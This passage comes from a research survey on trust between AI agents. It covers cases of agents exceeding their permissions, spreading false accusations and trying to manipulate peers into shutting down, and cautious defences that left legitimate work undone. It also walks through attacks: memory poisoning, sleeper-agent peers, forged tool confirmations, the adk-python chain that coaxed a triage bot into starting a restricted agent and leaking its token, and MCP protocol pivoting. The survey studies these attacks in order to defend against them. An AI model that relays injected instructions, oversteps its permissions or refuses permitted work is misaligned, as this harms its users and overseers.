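| Ahn and Chang | Hostile teammate | 98.5% to 100% | 87% to 100% | 38% to 83% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Documents | 6.5% to 97% | 94% to 98% | 60% to 89% |
| Yang and colleagues, original wording | One tool result | 61% to 99% | 33% to 90% | 14% to 24% |
| Yang and colleagues, optimized wording | One tool result | 77% to 100% | 31% to 93% | 29% to 64% |
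| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Outside content | 34% | Not separated | 17% |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | Outside content | 67% | Not separated | 65% |

The later stages probably apply to peers as well. Once a stored note no longer includes its source, an agent cannot treat a peer's claim differently from a web page's. How often the agent retrieves the note and acts on it should then depend on the note's content, the memory system and the model.

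Findings about how documents get text written to memory are harder to apply to peers. A peer could be more effective than a document because it can repeat a claim, adjust it to the agent's replies and present it as an answer to the agent's own question. It could also be less effective if the software keeps other agents' messages out of memory or the model is more suspicious of them. The study by Yang and colleagues is the closest match because its text came from a tool, and a remote agent's reply can also reach the client agent as a tool result, as in Unit 42's demonstrations. But the study used an otherwise trustworthy tool, not a peer that had spent several turns being helpful.

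### Peers approved once

An agent's trust in someone can also carry over from one session to the next. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help desk agent that reads a false log entry listing a user called Bob as a verified administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator access and records that he has it. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests more because of its own record. A false note that the user has approved a certain hotel's agent could have the same effect.

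A true record of approval can also go out of date. The hotel's agent may have deserved approval in March, but by June the hotel could have replaced the agent's model, sold the service to another company or lost control of it to an intruder. The agent card could still look the same and carry a valid signature.

Some peers may plan the change from the beginning. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a "sleeper agent" that behaves normally for a long period and then starts to write poisoned memories. The period of normal behavior could also raise its reputation score. The malicious teammate in Ahn and Chang's experiment is a partial example, because it gave useful answers while planting false ones. But it was hostile throughout, and its false claims gained credibility from the team's success rather than from its own good record. None of the experiments described above tested whether an agent notices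 when an honest peer is altered after being approved.

Attackers can even use stored history to fake an approval. Google's Agent Development Kit, which Unit 42 used for its session-smuggling demonstrations, can hold back a tool call until it receives confirmation. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, anyone able to add or change events in the session history could forge that confirmation, and the kit would run the tool.

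The kit did not check whether the agent had been given the tool, whether the tool required confirmation, or whether the confirmed details matched the original call. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Google fixed it in version 2.5.0.

In the Lisbon case, a forged event could make the travel agent's software treat the user as having agreed to pay for the whole stay. Comparing the confirmation with the original call would reveal a changed amount, but it might not reveal that an attacker had invented both, so the history also needs protection. A peer could exploit the flaw only if it could alter that history, and the entry does not indicate that a remote agent could do this through ordinary messages.

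### Keeping the source

The most direct remedy for lost provenance is to label content with its source before the agent decides what to store. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside documents in labels and told the model not to form memories from anything inside them. This cut the rate of writing memories about actions from 91.5% to 2% with GPT-5.5, but only from 97% to 70% with GPT-5.4. The effectiveness of labels depends on how reliably the model follows them, and the same would be true of labels marking text as coming from a peer.

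Srivastava and He propose a stricter method, which they did not test. The agent would sign each record of a task that it had completed and checked, and would ignore any record without a valid signature. This should stop an outsider from importing ready-made memories, as their README file did. It would not have stopped the malicious teammate, because that team had answered the earlier questions correctly and so would have signed the records, including the false corrections in them. To protect against a peer, the agent has to track the provenance of each statement in a record, not just of the record as a whole.

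### Screening what agents write

Another defence is to check content before it enters memory. Dash and colleagues tried four filters designed to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. A plausible statement about an employer's payment policy, for example, contains little suspicious wording for a filter to detect. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not improve its overall detection rate.

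Instructions to the model can work better, at least until the attacker adapts. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically refined a system prompt that told models not to store memories from outside content. The refined prompt reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored memories about beliefs and preferences from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attack could adjust to the new prompt format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of these memories under either attack.

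Wang and colleagues found that memory software defeated several older attacks by extracting facts and discarding the rest. One attack succeeded 72% of the time against a personal assistant that stored every message, but only 2% when the assistant used a memory system called Mem0. The researchers then designed an attack for such systems. They tied the false claim to a trigger phrase that resembled a name, in a single coherent sentence, so that the software would keep the two together. This attack succeeded 95% of the time against Mem0 when a later question contained the trigger.

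Deleting entries with improbable wording reduced the new attack's success rate to 40% at the strictest setting, but it also removed useful memories. Paraphrasing the entries and questions left the success rate at 77% or higher.

Reviewing conversations afterwards has similar limits. Ahn and Chang had another model look for suspicious behaviour in the team's discussions, and counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer flagged nothing. The attack success rate fell from 79.5% to 46% on questions about misconceptions, but only from 79% to 67% on medical questions, where the reviewer would have needed specialist knowledge to spot the error.

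### Separating memories by source

Xiong and colleagues combined several of these ideas. Their software records who wrote each memory and which earlier memories it came from, and gives it a risk score. It checks the memory when an agent writes or retrieves it, before it moves from one agent's private store to a shared one, and when another agent tries to use it. The software can therefore quarantine a suspicious memory or keep it in the store of the agent that wrote it.

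On the simulated apps with a Gemma model, teams with all four checks completed 88% of tasks correctly, and 0.1% of honest agents' outputs involved both a poisoned memory and a failure. With the retrieval check alone, teams completed 65% of tasks correctly, and 22% of those outputs involved both. In a different test, removing the check on moves into shared memory did more damage than removing any other check. Keeping a peer's claims separate from shared knowledge therefore seems worthwhile, at least where several agents use the same store.

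Much of this success depended on information that a deployed agent would rarely have. After each task, the software received feedback from the benchmark on whether the answer was correct, and it adjusted its trust in the memories used. A travel-booking agent might be able to confirm that a payment went through, but not that the user never wanted it. Without the benchmark's feedback, teams completed 68% of tasks, and 16% of outputs involved a poisoned memory and failed, even with all four checks in place. The defence also did poorly in a test of attacks through tools, where 56% of outputs on Gemma still involved a poisoned memory and failed.

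### Expiry

Deleting old memories limits how many sessions they can affect. In the illustrative case, deleting the prepayment note after two later sessions would reduce the risk of at least one harmful payment from 84% to about 60%. Most of the risk remains because much of it comes from the first few sessions.

Existing forgetting methods may protect an agent less than a fixed deadline, which applies regardless of a memory's content. These methods try to keep what seems important, and an attacker can make a memory look important. Wang and colleagues ran their attack against an agent that forgot memories in this way. The attack succeeded 95% of the time after ten rounds of harmless conversation and 90% of the time after 40.

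Accumulating honest memories gives an agent some protection, even if the hostile text is never deleted. When Yang and colleagues gave agents about 50 earlier conversations before the attack, all five memory systems retrieved the hostile text less often, and with Letta the agent never acted on it. With another system, Memora, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45% of the series, so an operator can't count on hostile text getting lost among other memories.

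A deadline for deleting a note also has to cover later records based on it. If the travel agent prepays in Porto and stores a record of the payment, that record has a later date than the original note and would expire after it. The software would need to delete both together, which it can do only if it saved the booking agent's remark as the new record's source.

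## How does trust in one agent expose others?

Trust between agents can be transitive. Suppose agent A trusts agent B, and B reads text from an outsider. If B passes on a request from that text, the request reaches A under B's name. If A checks that the message came from B, the check will succeed. The outsider doesn't need an account, a signature or direct contact with A.

Suppose the Lisbon user's travel agent can't charge a card and has to ask the user's finance agent to pay. The finance agent accepts requests only from the user's other agents, so it would ignore a message from a hotel. The hotel's booking agent can still reach it by persuading the travel agent to request the prepayment. The finance agent then receives a request from an agent it trusts, and nothing in the request shows that the hotel prompted it. Similarly, in the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, one agent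 read a poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had a terminal.

An honest agent can pass an attack to its peers if it mistakes an outsider's text for part of its job, so choosing honest peers is not enough protection. For example, a finance agent that never reads public text is still exposed to whatever its peers read, and connecting it to one more agent that reads public text increases its risk.

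### A public agent that could start a restricted one

In August 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a case of this kind in adk-python, the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit. Anyone can propose a change to such a repository by opening a pull request, which the maintainers review and merge or reject.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two groups of agents there. A triage agent read pull requests from the public, labelled them and could comment on them. Other agents could review code and carry out requests. These were meant only for maintainers and other trusted contributors, who started them by posting a comment that began in a certain way. The software decided whether to start an agent by checking the status of the account that posted the comment.

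The triage agent posted through an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had collaborator status. If an outsider could get the agent to post a comment with the right opening, the software would accept it as a collaborator's request.

Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the setup, not on Google's live repository. At first the triage agent ignored the planted text, because its system prompt told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the comment as a step in those guidelines. The comment started the restricted agent, which followed the comment's instructions and listed its tools. That agent could also run commands on its host machine, because the maintainers had not limited its built-in tools.

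An attacker could use those commands to copy the agent's GitHub access token. Anyone holding the token could edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and submit a review under the automated reviewer's name, but could not change the code. Lisichkin used these powers to fake a review history for a malicious pull request. A maintainer would see what looked like a colleague's request for an automated review, a favourable result and a label marking the change as approved.

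A person still had to merge the change. Google cited this when it declined to pay a reward, because its programme excludes software supply-chain attacks that depend on social engineering. It did credit the report and harden the repository. The human check offered real protection, but less than it appears to, because the maintainer would have relied on a record that the attacker could rewrite.

Shortly after Lisichkin found the first problem, the maintainers added two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed issues (bug reports and questions) whenever an outsider opened or updated them, and commented through the same adk-bot account. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted contributor requested it in a comment. Text in an issue could lead the first agent to post that request.

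The second agent was supposed to run only two programs, but one of them can launch others, so the restriction was easy to get around. The machine it ran on held adk-bot's long-lived access token and keys to Google's cloud services. In Pillar's demonstration, text in an issue led to the theft of the adk-bot token.

Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token would have let a thief change the main code directly. Google judged the impact lower than it might seem, because code from the repository is imported and reviewed internally before it reaches Google's own codebase. It confirmed that one of the exposed keys gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building with AI models. The maintainers had removed the affected workflows by July 2, and Google confirmed the fix on July 21.

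Pillar calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. The weakness was in a production system, but the first chain ran only in a replica, and Lisichkin reports no theft or malicious merge by an outsider. Others had already tried to inject instructions into the repository's agents, and one researcher had made the live triage agent repeat planted text. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the case as *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*.

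Lisichkin argues that each part of the system was defensible by itself, and that the problem was how one agent could start another. The account check correctly confirmed that adk-bot had posted the comment, but it could not show whether a collaborator had decided to write it or an outsider had dictated it. Giving the triage agent its own account with few rights would have blocked this route, even if outsiders could still control what the agent wrote.

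### Instructions that cross protocols

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, describes a similar attack through MCP and the protocols that connect agents. Mohiuddin calls it "protocol pivoting" because an attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something available only through another.

Antipov (2026) describes how a malicious instruction spreads between agents in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. A prompt injection reaches one agent, which passes the instruction to another as an ordinary task. The second agent receives the request from a trusted internal component and may check it less strictly than outside input. It then calls an MCP server, which may store credentials and have access to internal services. Each component is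 doing its normal job, so nothing obvious would cause any of them to stop.

The final step is especially dangerous if the MCP server is vulnerable to server-side request forgery, meaning it connects to addresses agents give it without checking where they lead. Whoever controls the agent's request can then direct the server to systems that outsiders cannot reach.

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organizations have since fixed versions of it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Google's version has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content.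 One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

The fixes are good evidence that the server flaw is common, but weaker evidence that instructions often spread from agent to agent, because an attacker could exploit the same flaw through a single agent. Measuring that spread would require counting how often each agent in a chain passes the instruction on and how often the last server carries it out.

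Researchers were studying such spread well before these protocols became common. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), cited in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), examined malicious prompts that pass between agents.

### What agents pass on to one another

*Agents of Chaos* includes several cases in which agents passed on what outsiders had told them. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026 while 20 people tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord servers, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

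In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it and later added hostile instructions disguised as holidays. Ash refused to follow them about half the time at first, but complied every time after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

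Ash also sent the link to another agent and explained the document, without being told to. The case does not establish that the second agent obeyed the document, but sharing a link is particularly risky because, unlike with an ordinary message, an outsider can change the page after the recipient has checked it. Every agent that saved the link will then read the new version.

In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made up an emergency in which a named person was threatening others. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post failed only because Moltbook had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

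An agent doesn't always pass such material on, so each agent in a chain can stop an attack as well as spread it. When a researcher asked one agent to publish a false system update, it decoded the text hidden in the update and found instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. It refused to publish the update, and refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

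Agents can also use the same connections to warn each other. A researcher asked each of two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After they read summaries of each other's work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. But the researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

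Doug and Mira also showed how agreement between agents can create false confidence. They received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's email and Discord accounts. Both correctly rejected it, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the reportedly stolen Discord account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support. If the account had been stolen, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

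These are single cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which is not meant for use by several people who don't trust one another, so the setup also went against the software's security advice. Ash ran on Kimi, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude, so the contrast between spreading attacks and spreading warnings could be due to the models.

### Many reports from one source

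Two agents that rely on the same source provide only one piece of evidence. In the networked study, Boots tested whether a coordinator agent was more likely to accept a false claim when several publishers repeated it. The coordinator always saw three reports and records of where they came from. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, the same small model as in Boots's experiment on earlier agreements.

The coordinator marked the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases when three publishers had based their reports on one unsupported assertion. It did so in 45 of 60 when one publisher had written all three reports, and in 45 of 60 when the same report was shown three times. Extra publishers made little difference, mainly because the coordinator was already easy to mislead. In event briefs, it accepted the false claim every time whether there was one publisher or three, so extra publishers could not raise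 the rate there.

The coordinator accepted true claims with independent support in all 60 cases, but it usually accepted unsupported claims too.

Boots then ran a network of 12 agents, divided equally among coordinators, researchers, verifiers and publishers. One researcher received the misleading reports at the start. Of the other agents, 40% went on to verify something without support or to request an action without permission, whether or not agents could publish their reports for others to read.

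Publishing false reports could still be harmful despite this result. Agents in both conditions could also share results privately, so the false claim could spread without being published. When publishing was allowed, 21 of the 90 published reports contained incorrect values marked as verified, and other agents could still use those reports after the test ended.

Withdrawing a claim doesn't remove the reports based on it. Boots compared two correction notices, each sent to all 12 agents. The first warned only about the original source, and the second also listed the later reports that had drawn on it. With the second notice, 8.1% of decisions were still invalid, compared with 14.4% with the first, and agents repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports rather than 16. The second notice was also longer and more relevant to each reader's work, so the list may not explain the whole improvement. Producing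 such a list requires a record of each report's sources.

Neither correction stopped agents from exceeding their permissions. With each kind of notice, coordinators requested an unapproved action in all 90 cases, and reminding them what the user had approved made no difference. A gateway outside the agents blocked every request. Some of these failures were probably ordinary model mistakes, because only 38 of 70 networks completed their work safely in separate tests with no attack. Even so, correcting a false claim clearly did not lead the agents to reconsider what they were allowed to do.

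### How one immovable agent shifts a group

When agents discuss a question over several rounds, a false claim can return to an agent that has already heard it, this time from a different peer. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse such discussions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. In a simple form, it is:

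xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

Here, xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after round t. It can represent the probability the agent gives to a false answer, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. λᵢ measures how open agent i is to its peers, and 1 − λᵢ is the weight it keeps on its starting opinion. Abedini and colleagues also let an agent give extra weight to its current opinion, which this example leaves out.

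Suppose an adversary holds its opinion at 1 and never changes it. Two honest agents start at 0, and each listens to the adversary with weight w and to the other honest agent with weight 1 − w. Both have the same openness, λ, so their opinions always match. They stop changing when

x = λ(w + (1 − w)x), which gives x = λw / (1 − λ(1 − w))

With λ = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the honest agents move to 0.4 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.62 after three, and they settle near 0.67. If they then have to choose between two answers, they will choose the false one. Reducing the adversary's weight, w, to 0.1 lowers the final value to about 0.29, so they keep the right answer.

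Even at that lower weight, the adversary moves the honest agents by only 0.08 in the first round, but they end up more than three times that far from where they started. The shift grows because each honest agent repeats to the other some of what it took from the adversary, so both hear the same false claim again from a peer they trust.

The model also applies when an agent has no contact with the adversary. Suppose agent A listens only to agent B, while B divides its attention equally between A and the adversary. With λ = 0.8 for both, B's opinion settles near 0.59 and A's near 0.47, so the adversary has moved A almost halfway to its own opinion through B.

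Lowering the adversary's weight gives lasting protection only if the honest agents keep some attachment to their starting views. If they keep none (λ = 1), they eventually adopt the adversary's opinion at any weight above zero. A weight of 0.1 only slows this down, and their opinions would still reach about 0.65 after ten rounds. A firm system prompt or repeated checks against a reliable database can keep an agent attached to its starting view.

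An adversary's influence also depends on how the agents are connected. In a star, every agent communicates only with a central one, as in many systems where an orchestrator assigns the work. If the central agent is an adversary, the others hear no one else, so with λ = 0.8 they settle at 0.8, however many honest agents are added. In a group where everyone hears everyone and divides attention equally, the adversary's influence shrinks as the group grows. The actual connections may also differ from the planned ones. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

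### Testing the model on real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. There were 100 questions about common sense and 100 about choosing the right software tool. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it and rebut its peers. It could only take part in the discussion, not rewrite other agents' instructions.

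The agents discussed the questions in ordinary language, without using the formula, and reported how likely they thought each answer was. The researchers then fitted the formula to those reports, and it explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. Adjusting the formula to each discussion could partly explain the good fit, so the researchers also fitted it to only the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three. It still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in those rounds.

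An attack's success was measured as the share of honest agents that went from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions the honest agents all got right without an attacker. In groups of six, the average was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, 33% when every agent heard all the others, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. The theory predicts this order. Larger groups were generally harder to mislead, and so were agents whose prompts made them more stubborn and persuasive. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, remained highly vulnerable with every prompt.

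The formula describes gradual changes in belief, so it fits a group debate much better than the adk-python case, where a single comment was enough to start the restricted agent.

### Adjusting trust as agents answer

Abedini and colleagues also tested a defence that gives less weight to unreliable agents. The system's owner occasionally asks questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before hearing from its peers. The software then attaches that score to the agent's messages. The other agents are instructed to follow the answer with the most support from trusted agents, even if a majority favours another.

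The researchers tried three ways of setting the scores. The first used ten warm-up questions and then fixed each score at the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The second started every agent at 0.5 and updated the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The third combined the warm-up with the random updates.

Another test used an adaptive attacker that knew which questions were part of the warm-up and answered those correctly. The table shows the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

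| Model | No defence | Random updates | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and updates, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against an attacker that was always wrong, but it made the adaptive attacker far more dangerous than it was with no defence. The adaptive attacker answered all ten questions correctly and earned a perfect score of 1, which could place it above honest agents that had made mistakes. The other agents then followed it because they had been instructed to.

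Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates are an effective countermeasure, and the updates did reduce the damage for every model. But with GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5, the adaptive attacker still misled more honest agents than an attacker did in a group without trust scores. Only Ministral and Qwen3 were better protected than without the scores. The researchers describe an attacker that knows the warm-up questions as a worst case, so an operator who can hide them may get better results.

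The defence also needs test questions that have known answers and resemble the decisions an attacker wants to influence. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might target only decisions the test questions do not cover. For example, the Lisbon hotel's agent could answer every question about prices and vacancies correctly and lie only about whether the user had agreed to prepay.

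## What does an agent lose by trusting its peers less?

An agent that refused every request from a peer would get a perfect score in most of the attack tests described so far, but it would be useless to the person who runs it. Some of the cautious models in *ConVerse* and *SEA* had a milder version of this problem and left legitimate work undone. To judge a defence fairly, researchers have to measure how much ordinary work still gets done as well as how many attacks fail.

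### The case for default trust

Delegation saves work only if the agent can rely on most results without redoing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) counts negotiation, contracts and verification as overhead, and points out that for short, low-stakes tasks this overhead can exceed the task's value. Greater trust reduces this overhead because the agent can monitor and verify less.

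Suppose the Lisbon user's travel agent could compare the district's hotels itself, using 10 units of computing, or delegate the work to a price-comparison agent, using 1 unit. The price-comparison agent is wrong one time in ten. A check that uses 2 units always reveals a mistake, and the travel agent then does the work itself. Delegating with the check uses 1 + 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 units on average. Without the check, computing and expected harm total 1 + 0.1L, where L is the harm from an undetected mistake, measured in the same units. Default trust is therefore better when L is below 30, which might be true of a slightly overpriced room but not of a non-refundable stay on the wrong dates. If the only reliable check were to repeat the whole comparison, delegating with the check would use 11 units, more than doing the work alone.

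*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a more general version of this choice, in which a worker can hand tasks to an AI system. It finds that a small change in ability can cause an abrupt switch between doing the work, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them. The same happens in the hotel example. If L is 40, checking is worthwhile when the peer is wrong 10% of the time (4 units with checking, 5 without), but not when it is wrong 5% of the time (3.5 with, 3 without). An agent trying to minimise this total would therefore stop checking altogether after a modest improvement in the peer.

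The calculation assumes that mistakes occur at a steady rate, which is reasonable for an honest peer. A hostile peer can wait until the checks stop, or lie only when L is large. Default trust is therefore easiest to justify where even a deliberate lie could do little damage.

### Measuring exposure at three levels of trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that raising trust between agents improves their cooperation but also makes them reveal more than they should, which it calls the trust-vulnerability paradox. The researchers ran 1,488 exchanges in which one agent, the custodian, held sensitive information and another, the seeker, asked it for help. The exchanges covered 19 scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The models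 dated from 2025 or earlier and had no tools, network access or memory from earlier runs.

For each task, the researchers defined the minimum information the seeker needed. A project manager preparing a budget, for example, needs the team's total payroll but not anyone's name, salary or home address. The over-exposure rate (OER) at trust level τ is the share of exchanges in which the custodian's output goes beyond that minimum:

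OER(τ) = exchanges with excess information at τ ÷ all exchanges at τ

Authorization drift (AD) is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels. If all three count equally, it is

AD = ⅓ Σ (OER(τ) − mean OER)²

Suppose a custodian has ten exchanges at each trust level and reveals too much in one at 0.1, four at 0.5 and seven at 0.9. Its over-exposure rates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.4, so its drift is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.06. A custodian that revealed too much in nine of the ten exchanges at every level would be far less safe but have a drift of zero, so low drift is a good sign only if the over-exposure rate is also low. Drift also doesn't show whether exposure rises or falls with trust. In one scenario, exposure fell from 0.8 to 0.4 as trust rose, and drift was still 0.036.

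The table gives the average exposure for each combination of model and software framework.

| Model and framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Reported drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 0.007 |
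| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% | 0.030 |

Average exposure rose with trust in all six combinations. Xu and colleagues conclude that LangGraph made DeepSeek more sensitive to trust than the other two frameworks did. They report a drift of 0.030 for LangGraph, but applying their formula to the three LangGraph rates gives about 0.009, which would put LangGraph close to AutoGen. The other five drift figures match the formula.

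The evidence that trust improved cooperation is much weaker. Xu and colleagues write that task success rose with trust for every model, but they give figures only for Llama (about 5%, 22% and 71%). These figures are identical to Llama's exposure rates, and the graph the paper cites plots exposure. The study therefore gives no separate measurement of what the agents gained from trusting each other.

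In some scenarios, the same act may count as both success and exposure. In one, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, and the manager can't move the gold without giving an employee the password. The strictest version of the measure counts any sensitive information as excess, so it would count a manager who shared the password to save the gold as having revealed too much.

### Did the design produce the result?

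According to Xu and colleagues, the trust setting affected the custodian's output in two ways besides telling it how far to trust the seeker. A higher setting loosened the custodian's disclosure gate, which controlled things like how readily it refused a request or asked for verification. It also made replies more detailed, which could mean adding information about individuals. An experiment that relaxes the disclosure rules at high trust will tend to find more disclosure at high trust, whatever the model's attitude to its peer.

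The low-trust prompts often gave the custodian a reason for suspicion as well as an instruction to be suspicious. In the Mars colony, the person asking for scarce medical supplies had misused them before. On the expedition, the custodian suspected that a geologist was likely to leak the password. The high-trust prompts described the same people as reliable colleagues. An agent that refuses supplies to someone who has misused them is responding sensibly to evidence, so its refusal is a poor measure of the effect of trust alone.

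These reasons for suspicion may explain where exposure rose most. In five of the six combinations, all but Llama's, it rose more between 0.1 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.9. For the other models, there is clearer evidence that a warning about a peer reduces disclosure than that praise increases it.

The samples were also small. The 1,488 exchanges were spread over 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six combinations, or about four per cell, so one reply could change a scenario's rate by about 25 percentage points. The averages are more reliable than the results for single scenarios.

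Some of the effect is probably real, since Buyl and colleagues found that describing a friendly relationship in a system prompt made models easier to persuade. A cleaner test would change only one sentence about trust and keep the disclosure gate and level of detail fixed. It would also count how often the seeker received what it legitimately needed.

### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama, one at a time. The first divided sensitive information among several custodians, so that a seeker needed a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. The second added a guardian agent, which gave the custodian compliance instructions and checked each reply before it went out. The guardian could allow the reply, cut it down, block it or ask for verification.

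| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek, split information | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, split information | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% |

Splitting information and using a guardian both helped most at high trust, where each nearly halved Llama's exposure. Splitting reduced drift by 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Llama, while the guardian reduced it by 38% and 84%. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend splitting as the main defence, with a guardian alongside it, although they did not test the two together.

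Drift is a poor basis for that choice because splitting lowered it partly by raising exposure at low trust, which brought the three rates closer together. The researchers attribute the increase to extra messages and metadata that their measure counts as slight exposure. For both models, the guardian left less exposure on average than splitting did. Neither defence reduced Llama's exposure at the middle setting, which represents default trust.

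The researchers write that the defences did not materially reduce task success, but again they give no figures. There is some reason to doubt this for the guardian, because its instructions required at least two independent checks before any operation involving accounts, money or personal information, and a refusal if the agent could not complete them. The custodian had no tools or network access and so had few ways to check anything, which means it may often have had to refuse. The exposure rate is the same whether a guardian removes the names from a payroll answer or blocks the whole answer, but the project manager can finish the budget only if the guardian just removes the names.

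### What warnings cost in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured security and cooperation separately. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and a technician that controlled a robot. Soon after work began, they sent one of the other five agents an instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. To succeed, the instruction usually had to pass from agent to agent until it reached the technician. The researchers tested every combination of model and defence with 12 such instructions, using each one three times.

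Two of the defences were warnings in the system prompt. The passive warning told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, added a false memory to each agent's history, in which the agent safely handled a suspicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. In the passive version, the agent ignored the request, and in the active version it also contacted a colleague. Vaccines work much like memory poisoning, except that the operator plants the memory to protect the agent.

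The researchers measured cooperation by giving agents with realistic message histories six unusual but harmless requests and counting how often the agents complied. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, all now old.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive warning | 87% | 52% |
| Active warning | 88% | 61% |
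| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

The warnings made the laboratory safer but reduced cooperation by 26 to 35 percentage points. The vaccines gave similar protection without measurably reducing cooperation. The differences in security between the active vaccine and the two warnings are within the margin of error, so the vaccines' clearest advantage is in cooperation.

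The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion with either warning, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion and left acceptance at 92%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, there was no trade-off between cooperation and security because the warnings reduced both. Its share of runs without an explosion fell from 86% to 72% and 67%.

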